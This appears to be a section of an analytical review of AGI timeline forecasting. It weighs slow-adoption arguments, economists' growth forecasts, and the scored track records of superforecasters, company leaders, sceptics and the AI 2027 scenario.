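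The strength of this argument depends on how fast companies would adopt a system close to AGI. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that AI is close to AGI, and thinks the economy would have a 95% chance of looking as it does now if AI is not close. If AI is close and companies adopt it fast, the forecaster might see only a 20% chance of effects as weak as today's. Observing those weak effects would then lower the 50% estimate to 17%. If slow adoption raises the 20% to 80%, the estimate falls only to 46%.

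Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI adoption to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Better models speed up only the early stages. For example, even if an AI does well on an exam, someone has to test it on patients, decide who is liable for its mistakes and reorganise the doctors' work before a hospital can let it choose treatments.

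The history of electric power gives them some support. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

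Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores show how useful AI is, since a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions. They argue both that AI is less capable at real work than it looks and that even very capable AI would spread slowly. Someone can accept the second claim and still expect AGI soon if they define AGI by what AI can do rather than by what it has changed.

The comparison with electricity weakens as AI becomes more like an employee. Factories had to be rebuilt to use electric motors properly, but offices already have procedures for giving work to new people. An AI that could learn a job, ask questions and use the existing software would need much less reorganisation. Liability laws and professional licensing would still slow its adoption in medicine and law.

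### Not capable enough, or not yet adopted?

Both explanations predict that the economy will look fairly normal for a while, so national statistics can't easily tell them apart. Some other observations can:

| Where to look | If AI is not capable enough | If it is capable but not yet adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on complete projects | Low scores | Scores close to those of professionals |
| Organisations that know AI best | They still need people for most work | They replace most of their staff long before others do |
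| Freelance marketplaces, where clients can switch quickly | Demand changes but does not collapse | Demand and prices collapse within months |
| New companies with no old systems | They need about as many people as their rivals | They win customers with a handful of staff |

So far, this evidence mostly suggests that AI is not capable enough to take over whole jobs. Fable 5 failed more than 80% of the freelance projects, and companies' reluctance to adopt AI can't have affected that result. Epoch AI had good reason to automate its own work but could not. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting as AI use grew, but AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients evidently still want people for a lot of this work.

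Slow adoption matters more for single tasks, especially in programming. Anthropic's staff report large gains from AI, while Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) report that AI has raised productivity, but the measured gains are smaller than they perceive. Programmers in METR's first trial also overestimated the benefit.

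The reasons for slow progress inside companies are disputed. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) argues that the gains won't appear in the data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. But executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues say their gains already come mainly from innovation and higher demand.

Weak effects today could also be followed soon by large ones, because a system can be nearly good enough for a job and still be of little use in it. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an AI's success on each is independent of its success on the others. If it meets each one 65% of the time, it completes the whole task 1.3% of the time. If it meets each one 95% of the time, it completes the task 60% of the time. An ability such as continual learning could have a similar effect on whole jobs. An AI that had every other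 ability might remain an assistant until it could also remember what its employer wanted. Revenue would then be a poor early sign of the change, although it has already grown faster than most forecasters expected.

This reply shows that AGI could be close despite the economic record, but it may still be far off, because the last requirements may be much harder to meet than the first. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments, so the missing 35% probably includes the hardest part of the work.

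### What economists forecast if progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to predict what AI will do to the American economy. They described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. This scenario goes beyond LEAP's definition by including robots, but it is not quite HLMI.

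Even then, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and all the expert groups together forecast about 4%. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth. Together, the expert groups attributed about half the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

A growth rate of 3.5% is high for a rich country, but far too low to indicate transformative AI. Karger and colleagues list the reasons people gave for expecting modest growth overall, including slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and shortages of infrastructure. Tasks that still need people could also limit growth. In a simple model where everything people want requires every kind of work, AI that did 30% of the work for free would let people move to the other 70%, and output would rise by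 about 43%. Growing at 3.5% for 20 years, rather than at the official long-run forecast of 1.7%, would raise output by roughly the same amount. The economists' forecast therefore matches what this model would predict if AI took over about 30% of all work, even though AI in the scenario is better than people at most work.

Perhaps they expect laws and habits to keep people in most jobs. They may also have found it hard to imagine the scenario fully. Some economic models produce very different results. In one by Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. Daron Acemoglu estimates that realistic adoption in the near term would add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

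The participants disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance that AI would make at least "moderate" progress by 2030, enough to do almost any five-day freelance programming job and to drive a taxi anywhere a person can. Yet the median forecast for overall GDP growth was 2.5% a year. Economists who predict ordinary growth may therefore still expect AI to keep improving.

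## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. But everyone who predicted human-level AI by a date that has already passed was wrong. This record is evidence against the claim that recent progress was overhyped, but it gives little support to any particular date for AGI.

### Sixty years of failed dates

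In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many similar claims. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that there would be humanlike computers by about 2010. Some pioneers correctly predicted what machines would do but expected it too soon. Simon and Allen Newell said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

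A list of failures can't show how often such predictions fail. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did a more systematic study in 2012, using 95 predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the experts' predictions looked much like the amateurs'. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022. He recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that the predictions were generally wrong, as was the reasoning behind them.

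This history is a good reason to distrust an AGI date that rests only on someone's reputation. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts based on measured trends, because the early pioneers had hardly anything to measure. Constant scepticism isn't a reliable way to forecast either. Someone who said every year that AGI was more than 20 years away would have been right from 1965 to at least 2006, but would be wrong in each of the 20 years before it arrived.

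### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters have more recently made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had settled by September 2025. Four of them concerned AI's test results, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened:

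| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes were not independent, and both groups may have made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The same calculation for the experts gives about 1 in 500.

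The same people expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of the previous 18 months found the same pattern. Todd is not a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he had argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating company hype. But most of the review's numbers come from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025, so he could not adjust the forecasts afterwards.

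| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
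| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's programming forecast was already well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. Even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected slower progress, predicting a score of at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

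Early reports of OpenAI's sales in 2026 were too high, but total revenue is still well above the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion. Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion in September, and OpenAI adds roughly $50 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Forecasters missed AI's progress in mathematics by the widest margin. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution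 to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer, a few months before the problem was solved, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander says leading forecasters have underestimated AI every year, although the same forecasting techniques work well in other fields.

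Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a model's odds of solving a problem double, a score of 2% becomes about 4%, while a score of 10% becomes about 18%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will therefore predict scores that are far too low, until the score approaches 100%.

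Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, so his scorecard doesn't show that they underestimated everything.

### The forecasts made for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The participants were fairly junior and came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than most AI researchers did.

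| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
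| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five tests of ability, those ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as expected. For revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified was the one test of ability on which the participants expected too much, and flaws in the test may partly explain why. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, after its audit found material flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that failed all of those could score no more than 84%. This isn't a strict limit, because Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Still, a model would have had to pass many of the flawed problems to reach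 a forecast of 88%.

Survey respondents with short AGI timelines (HLMI by 2030) made bolder predictions about the tests than those with longer timelines, but were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the other group, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups is small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

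These results fit with Todd's because the two groups of forecasters had different expectations. AI Digest's readers were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities, and in 2025 their forecasts were about right, while the more cautious LEAP panel's were too low.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of the period. In its scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company by early 2027, then speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent within the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

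The AI Futures Project has since graded its AI 2027 scenario by comparing how long each development took with how long the scenario gave it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. The scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It also had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

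By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The estimate rose from 65% partly because they had dropped some of the older predictions, including the missed predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025. The scenario's revenue forecast was far too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

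The scenario did worse on politics and security. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. It also predicted that the leading company would protect its secrets against major criminal hackers and dishonest employees, but its authors doubt that any company can do that against current AI agents. Their largest numerical error was expecting much more public concern about AI than there has been.

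The newest evidence is more favourable to the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's study of Anthropic is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. The result surprised the *AI 2027* team too, because by then they had moved to slower forecasts.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. That praise comes from Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, but few people in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, had written anything as accurate.

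This is a very good record for a scenario with so many specific claims. But its authors graded it themselves, and its boldest part, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence, is set in 2027 and can't be graded yet.

### Company leaders and their critics

Single dramatic claims have a worse record. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been resolved by September. Four of the five were wrong, all because they expected too much of AI. The one success was a bet by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win math Olympiad gold by 2025. Even he had thought this unlikely, giving it a chance of at least 16%, while his opponent, Paul Christiano, gave it 8%. The site picks the most dramatic predictions, which are probably less careful than most.

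Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, goes through Musk's record and finds the same prediction coming back with a later date. Marcus and other sceptics have made testable claims of their own:

| Person and date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about the jobs: the number of American radiologists rose 17% from 2014 to 2023 |
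| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress, but models do still make things up |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus, April 2024 | Musk's prediction will fail (he offered to bet on it) | Right |
| Ed Zitron, technology writer, November 2024 | Meta is "kind of a dying company" | Wrong: its revenue grew 22% in 2025 |
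| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Wrong for most companies |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong in general, though AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI will be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Open |

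Marcus has been right about AGI deadlines and wrong about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted in July 2025 what AI would do in mathematics, and Todd notes that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also drew up ten challenges for AI, looking ahead to the end of 2027, including writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In September Marcus said that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. That seems fair for the book, but another challenge was to turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which AI now often does.

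Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18. Amodei's claim about code fits, at least inside AI companies. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. But nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, and it doesn't account for Musk's claim about 2025, which he made 20 months ahead and which may take far more than three times that long to come true.

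### What company leaders gain from hype

Readers often dismiss short timelines because the people who announce them profit from them. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader compares AI executives to tobacco executives talking about cigarette safety, and says competition for investors practically forces them to exaggerate. Marcus argues that Musk always errs in the direction that raises his share price, and that technology reporters should question his motives as political reporters would.

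An executive's prediction that AGI is near is weak evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near. If the head of an AI company would have a 95% chance of announcing that AGI is near when it is, and an 80% chance when it isn't, the announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to 54%.

An executive's financial stake in AI doesn't show that the prediction is false. Hinton, Simon and Minsky were too optimistic without having an AI company to promote. Over the last 18 months, superforecasters and the public, who had no such stake, made larger errors about AI's abilities than the executives did. Many people without a stake also expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gives earlier dates than most executives. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that nobody can dismiss such views as the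 work of charlatans, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously.

Critics have incentives too. Luu thinks anger attracts readers to Zitron, whose figures often don't support his conclusions. When Zitron said that Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, all three had double-digit revenue growth, and they still do. A motive is a reason to check somebody's evidence, and in most of these cases the evidence is public.

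### How LEAP worded its scenarios

Even a careful survey can be hard to score. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked members what share of the panel would, at that time, pick each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question was about the share of votes. The two can differ, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

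For example, suppose 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 10% would if it weren't. A member who thought rapid progress had a 16% chance should then expect about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%). A member who was sure progress would be moderate could give the same answer if they expected the panel to disagree about it.

The blogger titotal explained the error to the Forecasting Research Institute, which corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

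Critics also objected that the slowest description was already ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. The survey had no option for less progress, which may have led members to treat this description as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "slow" would still be the best match for anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the level it described.

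Events since then have partly supported each side. In the slow description, AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, but in mathematics it passed that level within a year. Household robots are still well short of what that description predicted. Progress has been too uneven for any one description to fit, so members may disagree in 2030 about which came true.

### Why a good record on tests says little about AGI

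A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's test scores is not necessarily reliable about AGI. The main reason, given by Epoch AI, is that people can agree about the scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagreed much less about how fast benchmark scores would rise than about how close high scores would bring AI to doing people's jobs. If two forecasters predict a score of 95% on a programming test next year, but one expects AGI within three years of that score and the other within 20, a score of 95% would support both AGI forecasts equally.

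Someone could have predicted every mathematics score in 2025 and still have been wrong about how useful the models would be. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that many in the industry hoped reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also make models better at work that is hard to check. During 2025 it became clear that this was mostly not happening.

A year or two of results also provides fewer independent tests of a forecaster than it seems, because scores in mathematics, programming and computer use tend to rise together. Someone who guesses the general pace correctly will get most of them right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of human extinction by 2100. Extinction risk is a different question from when AGI will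 arrive, but both depend on judgements that short-term questions can't check.

Predictions about AGI itself will start to reach their deadlines in 2027. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, will exist by early that year. Redwood Research gave the company some credit for naming a date, but thought the prediction was unlikely to come true and wished it were more precise. Musk's new deadline and Marcus's challenges both expire at the end of 2027.

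Legg's forecast will be more informative because he gave a probability, 65% for minimal AGI before 2028. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that Legg's forecast and a sceptic's forecast of 10% are equally likely to be right. The observer's confidence in Legg's forecast should rise from 50% to 87% if minimal AGI arrives in time and fall to 28% if it doesn't. A miss would therefore count against Legg's forecast without refuting it.

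To judge forecasts of when AGI will arrive, people would first have to agree on whether it had arrived. One question in the 2022 tournament avoids this problem by depending on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
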